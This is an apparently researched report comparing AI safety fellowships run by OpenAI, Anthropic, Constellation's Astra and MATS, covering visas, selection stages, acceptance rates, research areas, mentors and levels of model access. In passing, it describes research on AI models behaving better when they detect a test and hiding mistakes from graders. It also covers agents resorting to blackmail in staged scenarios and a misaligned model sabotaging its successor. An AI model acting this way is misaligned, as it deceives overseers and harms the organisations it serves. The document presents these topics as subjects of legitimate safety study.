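Anthropic seems to be taking some recruitment back. For the January 2027 cohort, people interested in economics and policy apply through Anthropic's own listing, and their shared workspace is in San Francisco. (The weekly stipend in this listing is $4,615, up from $3,850 in July. Anthropic may have raised it for the other workstreams too.)

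Constellation's Astra program has the same schedule as OpenAI's pilot. The application deadline is May 3 and the program runs from September 14 to February 5, according to Granted AI, a funding directory that copied the Astra notice. The copy also lists November 6 as the date for acceptances, which is after the program starts and must be left over from the previous cohort's timetable.

Candidates could apply to both full-time programs but couldn't do one after the other. It isn't public whether Constellation lets OpenAI, Anthropic and Astra share applicants' test results.

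### Where fellows can live and work

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Astra | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Berkeley | Berkeley or London; San Francisco for economics and policy | Berkeley | Berkeley or London |
| Remote work | Yes, though Berkeley is reportedly preferred | Yes, within the US, UK or Canada | No | Not advertised |
| Visa help | J-1 and F-1, possibly others (reported) | None | Support and guidance | J-1 covered if needed |

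The J-1 is an American visa for exchange visitors, including researchers. The F-1 is a student visa that allows some work related to the student's degree, either during their studies (CPT) or usually after them (OPT). According to the copy of OpenAI's form on Scholars World, the company accepts both CPT and OPT, with approval from the student's university. That helps foreigners already at an American university, but not someone applying from abroad.

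Anthropic's fellows must have the right to work full-time in the United States, Britain or Canada, and they must be in that country during the program. Anthropic says it can't currently sponsor visas. The same rule appears in Anthropic's March listing and in its newest one, for January 2027. The newest listing also gives a stipend in euros, so Anthropic may plan to admit fellows elsewhere in Europe later.

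Anthropic does sponsor visas for full-time employees and keeps an immigration lawyer for this. It hasn't explained why it treats fellows differently. One possible reason is that fellows aren't employees, and most American work visas depend on an employer.

For example, a software engineer in Nairobi who has no right to work in any of the three countries can't join Anthropic's program, even remotely, unless she first gets a work permit on her own. One way is Britain's High Potential Individual visa, which doesn't require a job offer but is only for recent graduates of certain highly ranked universities.

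She could apply to OpenAI and ask about a J-1 visa. If she heard back on July 25, OpenAI's deadline for notifying applicants, she would have 51 days to collect the sponsor's paperwork, get an interview at the US embassy and move. That is tight, and in some countries the wait for an interview alone can be longer than 51 days.

Her fallback might be to work remotely from Nairobi. OpenAI allows remote work but doesn't name the countries where fellows may live, so she would need to ask whether Kenya is allowed. Her mentors in San Francisco would be 10 or 11 hours behind her.

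Astra would require her to be in Berkeley, so she could miss some or all of the program if her visa came late. MATS makes the clearest offer to someone in her position, because it covers travel and, if needed, the J-1.

People do make this kind of move. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* is by someone who was living in South Africa when MATS accepted them in mid-November. They resigned from their job the following Monday and gave six weeks' notice on their flat. The post lists applications to seven programs, including Astra and MATS, but not to Anthropic's. It doesn't explain why, but the visa rule would be reason enough.

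### What the programs look for

Anthropic tells applicants that they don't need a PhD, previous machine learning experience or published papers. The reposted OpenAI form has nearly the same sentence. Both companies want people who code well in Python and are keen to move into full-time empirical research.

OpenAI welcomes social scientists and people who study how humans use computers, while Anthropic's general criteria ask for a strong technical background in computer science, mathematics or physics. OpenAI's reposted criteria include research experience in any field. Anthropic also looks for people interested in a full-time job at the company, a criterion that doesn't appear in the OpenAI repost. Constellation wants Astra fellows who are motivated by catastrophic risk and plan to pursue a safety career or start a safety organization, but it doesn't require safety experience.

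These are minimum requirements, and successful applicants usually far exceed them. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a guide posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, estimates from anecdotal evidence that the median person accepted to a full-time, paid fellowship has a first-author paper at a top machine learning conference, or an equivalent.

MATS has better data on selection. MATS (2026) analyzed five cohorts and found that publications were the most consistent signal, so it recommended that reviewers keep considering them. It also found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organization helped more than any other type of reference. Newcomers from other fields are unlikely to have either.

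Applicants can still get in without them. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) is a detailed account by someone who won a place at Astra. The applicant's two references were a manager from an internship at an insurance company and a professor from a freshman-year research project. That project had led to a first-author conference paper on a topic other than safety.

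### The selection stages

OpenAI's process reportedly has three stages: a review of the application and references, then technical assessments and interviews, then a live interview with potential mentors. Anthropic's has the same first two stages and ends with a "research discussion". For its economics and policy fellows, Anthropic may leave references until later.

Neither company publishes its tests. Astra's are probably the closest guide, since Constellation recruits for all three programs. The applicant who got into Astra's January 2026 cohort spent 17.5 hours on the process:

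- 3 hours on the application
- 2 hours on a standardized coding test
- 7 hours on written work tests for particular groups of mentors
- 5 hours on a research assessment
- half an hour in an interview with a Google DeepMind researcher

For the research assessment, the applicant got a topic and had to form hypotheses, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation within the five hours. This is a small version of what fellows do, and much closer to it than the coding test is.

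The applicant spent even longer on MATS, 22 hours, and didn't get an offer. *Applying to MATS* estimates one to two hours for the general application, but this applicant spent four on it and another 13 on applications to individual mentors. Astra accepted the same coding score and references as MATS, which saved some work.

MATS changed its process for summer 2026. A language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell below the minimum standard, then graded the rest against set criteria. For empirical research, the grade was 50% research skills, 35% technical ability and 15% soft skills. Only people who passed both rounds applied to specific mentors, so most applicants probably avoided that step, which had previously taken 13 hours.

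MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the results:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Could apply to mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one group of mentors | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Almost two-thirds of applicants dropped out in rounds where a language model did the grading. Applicants whose text looked AI-written tended to do worse. In its analysis, MATS recommends a more explicit policy on AI use, partly for fairness.

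### Do the tests pick the right people?

In three MATS cohorts, a randomly chosen admitted applicant had a better coding test score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time. But among the people admitted, the scores had almost no relationship to how mentors later rated their work. MATS's analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

This is partly a statistical effect. Mentors rate only the people who got in, and most of them had high scores, so their scores vary too little to predict much. A test can still be useful for screening out people who can't code, even if it doesn't separate good fellows from very good ones. The applicant above scored a perfect 600 and got no offer from MATS, but knew people who got in with 480 or 500.

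The rest of the application didn't predict mentors' ratings well either, explaining between 8% and 34% of the variation, depending on the cohort. Many rejected candidates would presumably have done as well as some of those accepted. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published a comparable analysis. Their final conversations about research may predict performance better than a coding score, but their selection probably has the same problem.

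### What the calendars cost applicants

OpenAI accepted applications in a single round that lasted 27 days, and successful applicants could then wait up to 83 days for an answer. Anthropic accepts applications on a rolling basis, with a cutoff for each cohort, most recently October 18 for the January 2027 cohort.

| Cohort | Apply by | Decision | Start | Deadline to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pilot | May 3, 2026 | By July 25 | September 14 | 134 days |
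| Anthropic, July 2026 | April 26, 2026 | No date given | July 20 | 85 days |
| Anthropic, January 2027 | October 18, 2026 | No date given | January | 75 to 105 days |
| Astra, January 2026 | September 26, 2025 | November 6 | January 5 | 101 days |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | June 7, 2026 | No date given | September 28 | 113 days |

OpenAI allowed nearly as much time to choose its fellows as Anthropic left between its April application deadline and the start of its July program. Astra took 41 days to give applicants to its previous cohort a decision, half of OpenAI's maximum.

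The long wait is a problem for anyone with another offer. Anthropic's July cohort started five days before OpenAI's decision date, so someone with a place in it might have had to start or turn it down before hearing from OpenAI. An autumn offer from MATS could have caused the same problem, because MATS closed applications on June 7 and probably made at least some decisions before late July. With acceptance rates of a few percent, giving up a firm offer to wait would rarely make sense.

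OpenAI promised to notify successful applicants by July 25. It did not promise the others an answer by then, so they couldn't be sure when they would hear. Rejected applicants had few alternatives left by that date. The MATS deadline had passed, Anthropic was already filling its late-September cohort, and OpenAI had not announced a second round.

The 51 days gave successful applicants enough time to work a month's notice, but not the three months that some senior employees must give.

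Anthropic's schedule is more flexible for people who aren't ready yet. Someone who misses a cutoff can join another cohort a few months later, and Anthropic sometimes allows a different start date. But it doesn't publish a decision date, so a candidate who has two weeks to answer another program can ask Anthropic for a faster decision but can't count on getting one in time.

Programs that are slow to make offers probably lose some good candidates to faster ones. The applicant who got into Astra had also reached the final interview at LASR Labs, the London program, but canceled it after Astra made an offer.

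Astra's autumn round seems to have been slower, or at least less clear. On June 2, a month after the deadline, someone asked under bruce's Effective Altruism Forum notice whether anybody had heard back after the coding test, and nobody answered publicly.

### How hard is it to get in?

The *Roadmap* guide gives Anthropic's acceptance rate as "at most 1.6%", based on 32 participants from more than 2,000 applications for the autumn 2025 cohort, the program's second.

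The guide's footnote for these numbers leads to a social media post, not to anything Anthropic published. Virginia Tech's *ECE Ph.D. student awarded prestigious Anthropic Fellowship* (2025) gives the same figures, reporting that Anthropic accepted 32 out of 2,000 applicants. The two sources may not be independent, since both could be based on something the new fellows were told. But the numbers are specific and they agree, so they are probably about right.

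The guide counts only participants, and some applicants may have declined offers. If Anthropic made 40 offers to fill 32 places, for example, an applicant's chance of an offer was about 2%.

The figure is also more than a year old, and probably more than 150 fellows have joined Anthropic's program since then. Applications have probably grown too, but Anthropic hasn't published their number, so outsiders can't calculate the current rate.

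MATS and Anthropic drew about the same number of applicants, but MATS had room for about four times as many people, so its acceptance rate was much higher, at 5.7%. The MATS rate varied by subject, from 2.2% for people interested in computing infrastructure to 6.4% for empirical research, though applicants could choose several tracks.

According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, completed applications to the program rose 71%, from 1,296 for the previous cohort to 2,210 for summer 2026.

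There is no reliable acceptance rate for OpenAI or Astra. The guide's estimate for full-time, paid fellowships is 3% to 10%. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open*, about a smaller program, gives a range of 1% to 5% for similar programs and about 3% for Pivotal itself. The acceptance rate for OpenAI's pilot was most likely in the low single digits, given the company's fame and the high stipend.

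*Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* points out that an applicant is not a random draw from the pool, so their chances can be very different from the overall acceptance rate. It suggests looking at past fellows, because someone with a similar background probably has a much better chance than average. OpenAI's applicants couldn't do this, since the program had no past fellows.

### Complaints from applicants

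*Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* contains the most detailed complaints. They concern seven programs, including Astra and MATS but neither lab's fellowship, and the post usually doesn't name the program responsible. Its writer, who is South African, did get into MATS and loved it.

One author complains that programs don't explain at the start how many rounds there will be, when each is due or how long it will take, and argues that this favors people with plenty of free time over the best candidates. Several programs also put their second-round deadlines on the same weekend, which is especially hard on people with full-time jobs. Choosing mentors is also slow, since reading about ten of them at 20 minutes each takes more than three hours.

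The author's worst experiences were with software that monitors candidates during online tests. It canceled one session without explanation, and the author stayed in consideration only because they had made a separate screen recording. Another time, the software did not work over their home Wi-Fi, so the author used mobile data for a three-hour video call. A practice session before the test would catch many of these problems and cost the programs very little.

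Another complaint was that rejection letters said the program was impressed by the application but gave no specifics. The author suggests that programs write letters of recommendation for the strongest candidates they reject, which other fellowships could use to save reviewing time. This would work only if the large programs trusted one another's judgment. The idea is plausible because Astra and MATS already share test scores and references.

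Some smaller programs made clear mistakes in handling applications. According to *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, the Center for Human-Compatible AI accidentally invited every internship applicant to the second stage, then sent rejections an hour later. MARS, a part-time program, sent a rejection email that let everyone rejected in that round see who the others were.

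The organizers have given little public response, though the lead writer of Constellation's rejection email has publicly invited suggestions for improving it.

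## What do fellows work on, and who supervises them?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish quite different lists of research areas for their fellows, but their mentors study many of the same problems. Mentors supply the project ideas at Anthropic, and probably at OpenAI too.

### OpenAI's priority areas

OpenAI hasn't published sample projects for its fellowship, so the questions in this table are illustrations. Four of them (on robustness, scalable mitigations, privacy and agentic oversight) are adapted from projects that OpenAI's safety researchers offer through MATS.

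| Area | Aim | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | Finding out how safely a model behaves | Does a model break its rules more often when it doesn't seem to be in a test? |
| Ethics | Working out how a model should treat people and what it should refuse to do | Should a model help a manager write a legal but humiliating message to an employee? |
| Robustness | Making models and safeguards hold up under attack or in unfamiliar conditions | Can a single trick get past many safeguards, including ones the attacker has never seen? |
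| Scalable mitigations | Building safeguards that keep working with more capable models and more users | Can a company stop banned users from coming back with throwaway accounts? |
| Privacy-preserving safety methods | Preventing harm without exposing people's data | Can a monitor detect dangerous requests without anyone reading the conversations? |
| Agentic oversight | Watching AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own | When a coding agent asks for more permissions, can another model decide whether to approve? |
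| High-severity misuse | Preventing the most damaging uses of AI | Does a model help a beginner make a biological weapon more than a search engine would? |

One project can fit several areas. For example, a monitor that detects requests for weapons instructions while keeping conversations private would fall under privacy, scalable mitigations and high-severity misuse.

OpenAI also wrote that it was especially interested in "empirically grounded" work that matters to the wider research community. That makes it safer to propose experiments than pure theory, even in ethics. For example, someone who wanted to study the humiliating message could ask a few hundred people what the model should do and compare their answers with what several models do.

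### Anthropic's safety areas

Anthropic briefly defines each safety area in its job listing. The aims below follow those definitions, and the questions are again examples.

| Area | Aim | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Keeping models helpful and honest even when they know more than the people checking them | Can someone who doesn't understand a long proof still find the error in it with a model's help? |
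| Adversarial robustness and AI control | Keeping models harmless when people attack them or conditions are unfamiliar | Can a weaker but trusted model notice when a stronger one hides a flaw in its code? |
| Model organisms | Creating misaligned models on purpose, to learn how misalignment arises | If a model learns to cheat on coding tests, does it also become less honest in conversation? |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Understanding what happens inside a model | When a model explains how it did a sum, is that how it really did it? |
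| Model welfare | Understanding whether a model could have welfare, and what to do about it | Does a model keep avoiding the same tasks when researchers change the wording? |

Model welfare, probably the least familiar of these, concerns whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Nobody knows how to settle that question, so a four-month project would have to study something easier to measure, such as how stable a model's apparent preferences are.

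### Where the lists overlap

Anthropic and OpenAI both list robustness and some form of oversight. Anthropic's scalable oversight is mainly about judging answers that are too hard for people to check, while OpenAI's agentic oversight is about monitoring what a system does. These are much the same problem when an agent writes more code than anyone can read.

Both labs also want work on misuse, which Anthropic covers mostly through robustness and a separate security workstream. Only OpenAI lists safety evaluation as a separate area, but Anthropic's fellows also build tests, for example in model welfare.

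Ethics and privacy are only on OpenAI's list. Interpretability, model organisms and model welfare are only on Anthropic's.

These differences look smaller when compared with the projects OpenAI's safety researchers offer at MATS, which cover scalable oversight, AI control, monitorability and interpretability, adversarial robustness, and security. Monitorability is how well people can tell what a model is doing from its internal activity or the reasoning it writes out. Anthropic lists all of these topics except monitorability in its own calls for fellows. The MATS stream is a separate program and OpenAI's fellowship may have a different emphasis, but many of the same people are potential mentors in both.

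OpenAI's researchers also offer MATS fellows some less technical projects on the model spec (OpenAI's document on how its models should behave), AI systems that do AI research, and the danger that AI concentrates power in a few hands. For these projects, they accept strong writing and conceptual analysis in place of machine learning experience. If the safety fellowship has similar projects, they would suit the social scientists whom OpenAI invited to apply.

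Model welfare is the clearest difference between the labs. It isn't mentioned in OpenAI's announcement, in the copy of the application form on Scholars World, or among the sample projects at MATS. OpenAI's list of areas is open-ended, so a fellow could still propose it, but would have no obvious mentor.

### Anthropic's other workstreams

Besides safety, Anthropic's program has four workstreams:

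- Security. In a January 2026 listing for security fellows, Anthropic asked for people to speed up the use of AI to defend code and infrastructure. It argued that models had become useful for this in practice, and that Claude could already beat human teams in some cybersecurity competitions. Fellows have also studied how far models could automate attacks, which helps defenders prepare but could also help attackers.
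- Machine learning systems and performance. Work under this name usually makes models faster or cheaper to train and run.
- Reinforcement learning. Fellows may build practice tasks and ways to score them.
- Economics and policy. Anthropic called this workstream "Economics & Societal Impacts" in July. By September its name was "The Anthropic Institute Fellows", according to USC Viterbi.

Fellows in the reinforcement learning and machine learning systems workstreams are the most likely to make Claude more capable, but a workstream's name doesn't determine whether a project is safety research. A fellow who builds coding tasks to raise Claude's success rate is doing capabilities research, while one who uses the same method to build tasks that penalize Claude for cheating is doing safety research. Kaiwen Wang, an OpenAI researcher and potential mentor in the company's fellowship, works specifically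 on reinforcement learning for safety.

### Has Anthropic separated the applications?

For applications due January 12, 2026, Anthropic ran safety and security as partner programs and told people to apply only to the one that suited them best. By July, it had one application for all five workstreams. It asked for applicants' preferences but considered everyone for every workstream by default.

Someone who applies because they worry about catastrophic risk could therefore be considered for a project that makes Claude more capable. They can state a preference, and could presumably decline the project.

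Because the application was shared, Constellation, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, was also helping to recruit people for capabilities research. Fellows on capabilities projects applied through its portal, though it doesn't support those fellows. In July, Anthropic still planned to separate the two kinds of application "in future rounds".

So far there is public evidence of only a partial change. The separate listing for economics and policy isn't the split Anthropic had planned, and the September notice from USC Viterbi still covered all five tracks. Anthropic's autumn call for the January 2027 cohort described only safety and security research and gave a single application link. The company may have moved the capabilities workstreams elsewhere without announcing it, but no separate application for them had turned up as of early December.

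### How Anthropic's fellows get a project

At Anthropic, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. Applicants name the workstreams they prefer and go through the selection stages.
2. Mentors "pitch" project ideas to the fellows.
3. Fellows choose a project, and Anthropic matches them with mentors.
4. Fellows and mentors shape the project together.
5. Fellows do the research. Mentors guide them and visit the shared workspaces.
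6. Fellows aim to finish with something public, usually a paper.

Suppose a mentor wants to know whether models hide their mistakes when another model is grading them. A fellow who picks this idea might narrow it to coding tasks and three open-weight models. After two weeks, she might find that the models make too few mistakes to study, and she and the mentor might agree to switch to harder tasks. In this example, the mentor proposes the question and the fellow makes most of the decisions about how to answer it.

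Fellows often seem to work in small teams. Anthropic's January listing gives three past projects as examples, and each had at least two fellows and two mentors. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, for instance, worked on interpretability tools with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. Anthropic chose these examples itself, so they may not be typical.

Some details aren't public, including how often mentors meet their fellows, how many fellows each mentor takes, and who gets a project that several fellows want. An applicant could ask about these during the research discussion.

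### Who proposes the project at OpenAI?

OpenAI describes its fellowship as support for "independent" research, but doesn't explain in its announcement who comes up with the projects. "Independent" may only mean that fellows work outside the company.

The application process suggests that fellows don't need to bring their own projects. According to Scholars World, applicants had to submit references, a resume and a record of their academic or professional accomplishments, but not a research proposal. A program that expected fellows to arrive with their own projects would almost certainly have asked for a proposal.

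OpenAI's stream at MATS suggests the same. Most fellows in that stream work closely with one or two mentors on something that fits the mentors' ongoing research. The organizers match people by fit, and they give more weight to a specific interest shared with one or two mentors than to a broad interest in safety. Applicants must also be able to complete a substantial project, such as a "paper, benchmark, dataset, or production-quality tooling". OpenAI uses the same wording for its own fellowship, but without the tooling. The same team may well have written both descriptions, and it is unlikely to run the two programs in completely different ways.

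An OpenAI fellow most likely agrees on a project with a mentor who already works in that area, though the fellow might suggest the specific idea. OpenAI hasn't confirmed any of this.

The two labs also seem to match fellows with mentors at different times. OpenAI's candidates reportedly have a live interview with potential mentors before getting an offer, while Anthropic's fellows choose among the pitches after they are admitted. Meeting early lets both sides check whether they would work well together, but a strong candidate could miss out because the right mentor has no room. Anthropic's approach is probably better for people who have broad interests or are new to the field.

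### Which teams the mentors come from

Nine of the 16 potential mentors in the repost of OpenAI's form are also among the 18 mentors in the company's MATS stream.

The MATS profiles show what most of the nine do at OpenAI. Four work on monitoring or oversight:

- Tomek Korbak monitors AI agents for misalignment.
- Maja Trebacz works on control, and her team builds oversight systems for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.
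- Micah Carroll works in safety oversight research.
- Dylan Sam monitors models for harmful behavior and also works on safer training data.

Tom Dupre la Tour works on interpretability, Xiangyu Qi on robustness, Gabriel Wu on alignment, and Kaiwen Wang on reinforcement learning. The profile of the ninth, Isak Czeresnia Etinger, doesn't list a team.

Agentic oversight therefore looks like the easiest of OpenAI's priority areas to find a mentor in. Ethics and privacy look harder, because none of the nine profiles lists either as a specialty. The repost gives only names for the other seven people, who may include mentors for those areas. Christopher Choquette Choo, an OpenAI researcher with a background in privacy, mentors at MATS but isn't on the fellowship's reported list.

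Not all mentors are senior. Carroll is on leave from a PhD at Berkeley, and Wu ran Harvard's AI safety student group before joining OpenAI. A fellow with ten years in cybersecurity could easily have a mentor who is younger and has worked for less time but knows much more about how OpenAI trains and monitors its models.

Anthropic publishes its mentors' names without their teams. They include Kyle Fish, best known for research on model welfare, and Logan Graham, best known for leading the Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. The January list had 15 names, and the July list for the safety workstream had 13. Jan Leike and Nicholas Carlini were no longer listed. Carlini had supervised a security project, so he may have moved to the security workstream's list.

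Neither list is complete. Both omit Ameisen and Lindsey, who supervised the interpretability project. Fellows can also have a mentor from outside the company. Owain Evans of Truthful AI, who is also an Astra mentor, helped supervise an Anthropic fellows' project on how models pass on hidden traits through training data.

Many of these people have worked together before. Korbak used to work at Anthropic on making models more honest. Before that, he was a visiting researcher at New York University with Ethan Perez and Sam Bowman, who are now mentors at Anthropic. These shared colleagues may help explain why the two labs' safety researchers have similar interests.

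### How the topics compare with the wider field

In a December 2026 analysis of fellowship topics, Garg labeled projects and mentor streams from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp by research theme. Garg, who has been applying for such positions, calls fellowship projects "more like a bet than a menu". On this view, each project is a guess about what will be worth knowing, and the lists together show which topics people in the field expect to matter.

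This method measures what mentors offer, not which projects fellows chose or finished. The result also depends on how much weight each project gets, because the programs differ greatly in size and intensity. SPAR, which pairs people with mentors for part-time research, listed 137 projects for spring 2026. If each of these counts as much as a full-time place at MATS, SPAR will have a large effect on the totals.

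Labeling is difficult too, since many projects fit more than one theme. Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of the University of California, Berkeley, offered a SPAR project to build a "neural circuit breaker", which would detect signs of deception or power-seeking inside a model and stop it before it acts. SPAR tags the project as alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. If an analyst gave each project only one label, the choice of label could make any of those three themes look more or less popular.

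The circuit breaker also shows that a lab's topics can spread to programs it doesn't run. It builds on research by Anthropic and its fellows on agentic misalignment, in which AI agents harm the company they work for.

Independent programs cover subjects that don't clearly fit either lab's list of safety topics. In another SPAR project, Janika Schmitt of Sentinel Bio proposed comparing how synthetic DNA orders are screened with how governments regulate similar problems elsewhere. OpenAI's fellowship does cover biological misuse, but an applicant there would probably do better proposing an experiment on a model.

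*Whose Safety?* found a shift in published research toward robustness and control and away from interpretability, and OpenAI's priority areas closely fit that shift. Anthropic's list also includes robustness and control but has interpretability as a separate area. Neither list includes agent foundations, a theoretical branch of safety research, so a mathematician who wants to work on it will probably have to look outside the labs.

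## What access to models do fellows get, and what research does it allow?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety fellows work mostly with models that anyone can use. OpenAI rules out access to its internal systems, and Anthropic doesn't promise access to its own. Plenty of safety research can be done with public models, but some questions are nearly impossible to answer without internal access.

### Five levels of access

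| Access | What the researcher can do | A question within reach | A question out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text through an API | Send prompts and read answers | Does the model resort to blackmail in a staged scenario? | Does it have a bad habit that no prompt has triggered yet? |
| Output probabilities | See how likely each next word was | How close did the model come to a harmful answer? | What inside the model made that answer likely? |
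| Fine-tuning through an API | Train a private copy on new data | How few examples does it take to undo a model's refusals? | Which parts of the model did the training change? |
| Full weights | Read and alter the model's internals | Does the model internally recognize a test? | Which training data taught it to? |
| Internal access | Use a lab's unreleased models, training data and tools | When in training did a problem begin, and did the lab's monitoring catch it? | Do rival labs have the same problem? |

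("Weights" is another word for a model's parameters.)

For example, the level of access affects how a fellow could test whether a model behaves better when it detects that it is being evaluated.

A fellow who can see only the model's text can write two versions of the same task, one obviously artificial and one that looks like ordinary work, and compare the model's behavior. If it behaves worse in the realistic version, she has evidence that its behavior depends on how realistic the task looks. She learns little if it behaves the same in both, because it may have recognized both as tests.

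Output probabilities give a fellow a finer measurement than the model's answer alone. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token as it writes, and some APIs return the few highest probabilities. A fellow could ask the model whether it is being tested and find that "yes" had a probability of 30%, even though the model answered "no".

Token probabilities can also greatly reduce the number of runs needed to study rare behavior. If a harmful answer begins with a token that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing, a fellow would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. If the API returns that token's probability, one run is enough. This works less well for models that reason at length before answering, since the answer's probabilities depend heavily on the reasoning the model has just written.

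When a company offers fine-tuning through an API, the researcher uploads examples and the company trains a private copy of the model on them. Our fellow could train the copy on invented documents in which tests always contain a certain code word, then give it tasks without that word. If the training works, the model should act as though nobody is testing it. But the company decides what data to accept, and it keeps the weights, so she can't examine the copy's internals.

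A fellow with full weights can record the model's internal activity while it processes tests and ordinary requests, find a pattern that separates the two, and suppress that pattern while the model runs. If the model then behaves worse, its recognition of the test was probably improving its behavior.

Someone with internal access could also examine versions of the model saved at different points in training to find out when the pattern appeared, and check how the model behaves in real work inside the company.

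The levels can't be strictly ranked, because the full weights of an open-weight model reveal far more than an API does, but about a different model. There are also useful levels in between. For example, many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and outsiders can't always read this "chain of thought" in full. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists raw chains of thought as part of the "privileged access" that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, had to negotiate.

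### What each program offers

OpenAI says fellows will receive "API credits and other resources as appropriate, but will not have ...". It doesn't specify whether the credits cover fine-tuning or whether the "other resources" could include raw chains of thought, so a fellow whose project depends on either would have to ask.

Anthropic is a little looser in its wording and says its fellows "primarily" use outside infrastructure, such as open-source models and public APIs. That wording allows exceptions but doesn't guarantee any, so applicants can't count on one when planning a project.

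Anthropic's newer placements offer more. The Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship includes "access to frontier Claude models and internal evaluation tooling". Evaluation tooling is normally software that runs a model through many tests and scores its answers. Anthropic doesn't mention weights, training data or unreleased models in the offer, and "frontier Claude models" could mean the best models already on sale.

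So philosophers in that program get a written promise of access to some internal tools, while engineers in the safety fellowship don't. This is likely because the philosophers are there to test and improve Claude, which would be hard without the company's own tests. The philosophers also sign a fixed-term contract through an employer of record and usually work in San Francisco, which probably makes it easier to protect confidential material.

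Anthropic's residents will work with frontier models too, which again may or may not include unreleased ones.

Constellation and MATS don't have frontier models of their own. Their fellows can use anything public, and a mentor who works at a lab can give them more access only if the lab agrees.

| Program | Closed models | Internal systems |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Public models, with API credits | Ruled out |
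| Anthropic Fellows Program | Mainly public APIs | Not promised |
| Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship | "Frontier Claude models" | "Internal evaluation tooling" |
| Anthropic Residency | Frontier models | Unclear |
| Astra and MATS | Public models | Only if a mentor's lab agrees |

Fellows in any of these programs can also download open-weight models and study their full weights, though this doesn't give them the weights of GPT or Claude.

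### Is API access too shallow?

Most arguments against relying on APIs come from people who study audits, in which outsiders check whether a company's model is safe. Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss problems they could find by examining the model's internals. They said auditors also need to know how the company trained and uses the model.

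Since then the argument has moved on from how deeply outsiders can look to when they can look. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for scheming, set out the newer version in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outside evaluators often got only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo gives three reasons why that isn't enough:

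- Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. A misaligned model might try to sabotage its successor, for example.
- Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers everything the model does.
- Models can notice that they are in a test, which makes their behavior in tests harder to interpret.

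Apollo also points to a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so tests on the final version could not have caught it. Apollo was working toward becoming an evaluator embedded inside a lab when it wrote this, so it had something to gain from the argument. But the first two points are hard to dispute, because outsiders can't learn through an API what a lab's monitoring missed.

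The objection is weaker for fellows than for auditors, because an auditor has to reach a verdict on one company's model, whatever access that takes, while a fellow can choose a question that public access can answer. The results can still be important. For instance, Anthropic's fellows have shown that models from several labs resort to blackmail in staged scenarios, and that one model can pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data.

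The limits matter more in some of OpenAI's priority areas than in others. A fellow working on robustness can attack a public model and see whether the attack works. One working on agentic oversight can build a monitor and test it on open-weight agents, but can't find out whether it would catch anything that OpenAI's own monitors miss unless a mentor runs it inside the company. OpenAI hasn't announced whether mentors may do that.

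### How good a substitute are open-weight models?

Open-weight models let researchers see much of what an API hides, and the best of them are now close to the best publicly available closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap with an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

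On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi's gap was only 64 days when its weights became public on November 4.

Other measurements give a slightly longer lag. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, and cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI. Both figures predate K3.1 Pro's release.

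A lag of three or four months is short enough for most research on how models work. It is also shorter than OpenAI's fellowship, so a fellow's best choice of model may change during the program. Someone who started on September 14 with Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, could have switched to K3.1 Pro in the eighth week, but this might not have been worthwhile because it could mean repeating seven weeks of experiments.

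Size is a bigger practical problem. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which need 1,100 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, roughly what a fellow's compute budget would rent, has 640 gigabytes of chip memory. A fellow could compress the model to half a byte per parameter, which would leave little memory for anything else, or rent newer chips for less of the month. Many will sensibly choose a much smaller model, which will be further behind the frontier than the gap Raschka gives.

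Open weights also come with little information about how the model was trained. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe required by the standard definition of open source. A fellow can therefore find a worrying pattern inside Kimi but can't trace it back to the training data.

Some models, such as EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo, are exceptions because they come with training data and code as well as open weights. Lambert (2026) makes this distinction in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture for an AI safety course at Harvard. A fellow could remove some of the data, retrain a small version of the model and see what changed. But fully open models tend to be less capable, so a frontier model might not respond in the same way.

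Two models with equal scores can also differ in ways that matter for safety. In the fellows' study of hidden traits, a model with a preference for owls passed it on to another model through lists of numbers, but only when both came from the same base model. Someone who tested only one pair with different base models would have concluded that the effect didn't exist. Similarly, a weakness in Kimi may be absent from Claude, or vice versa.

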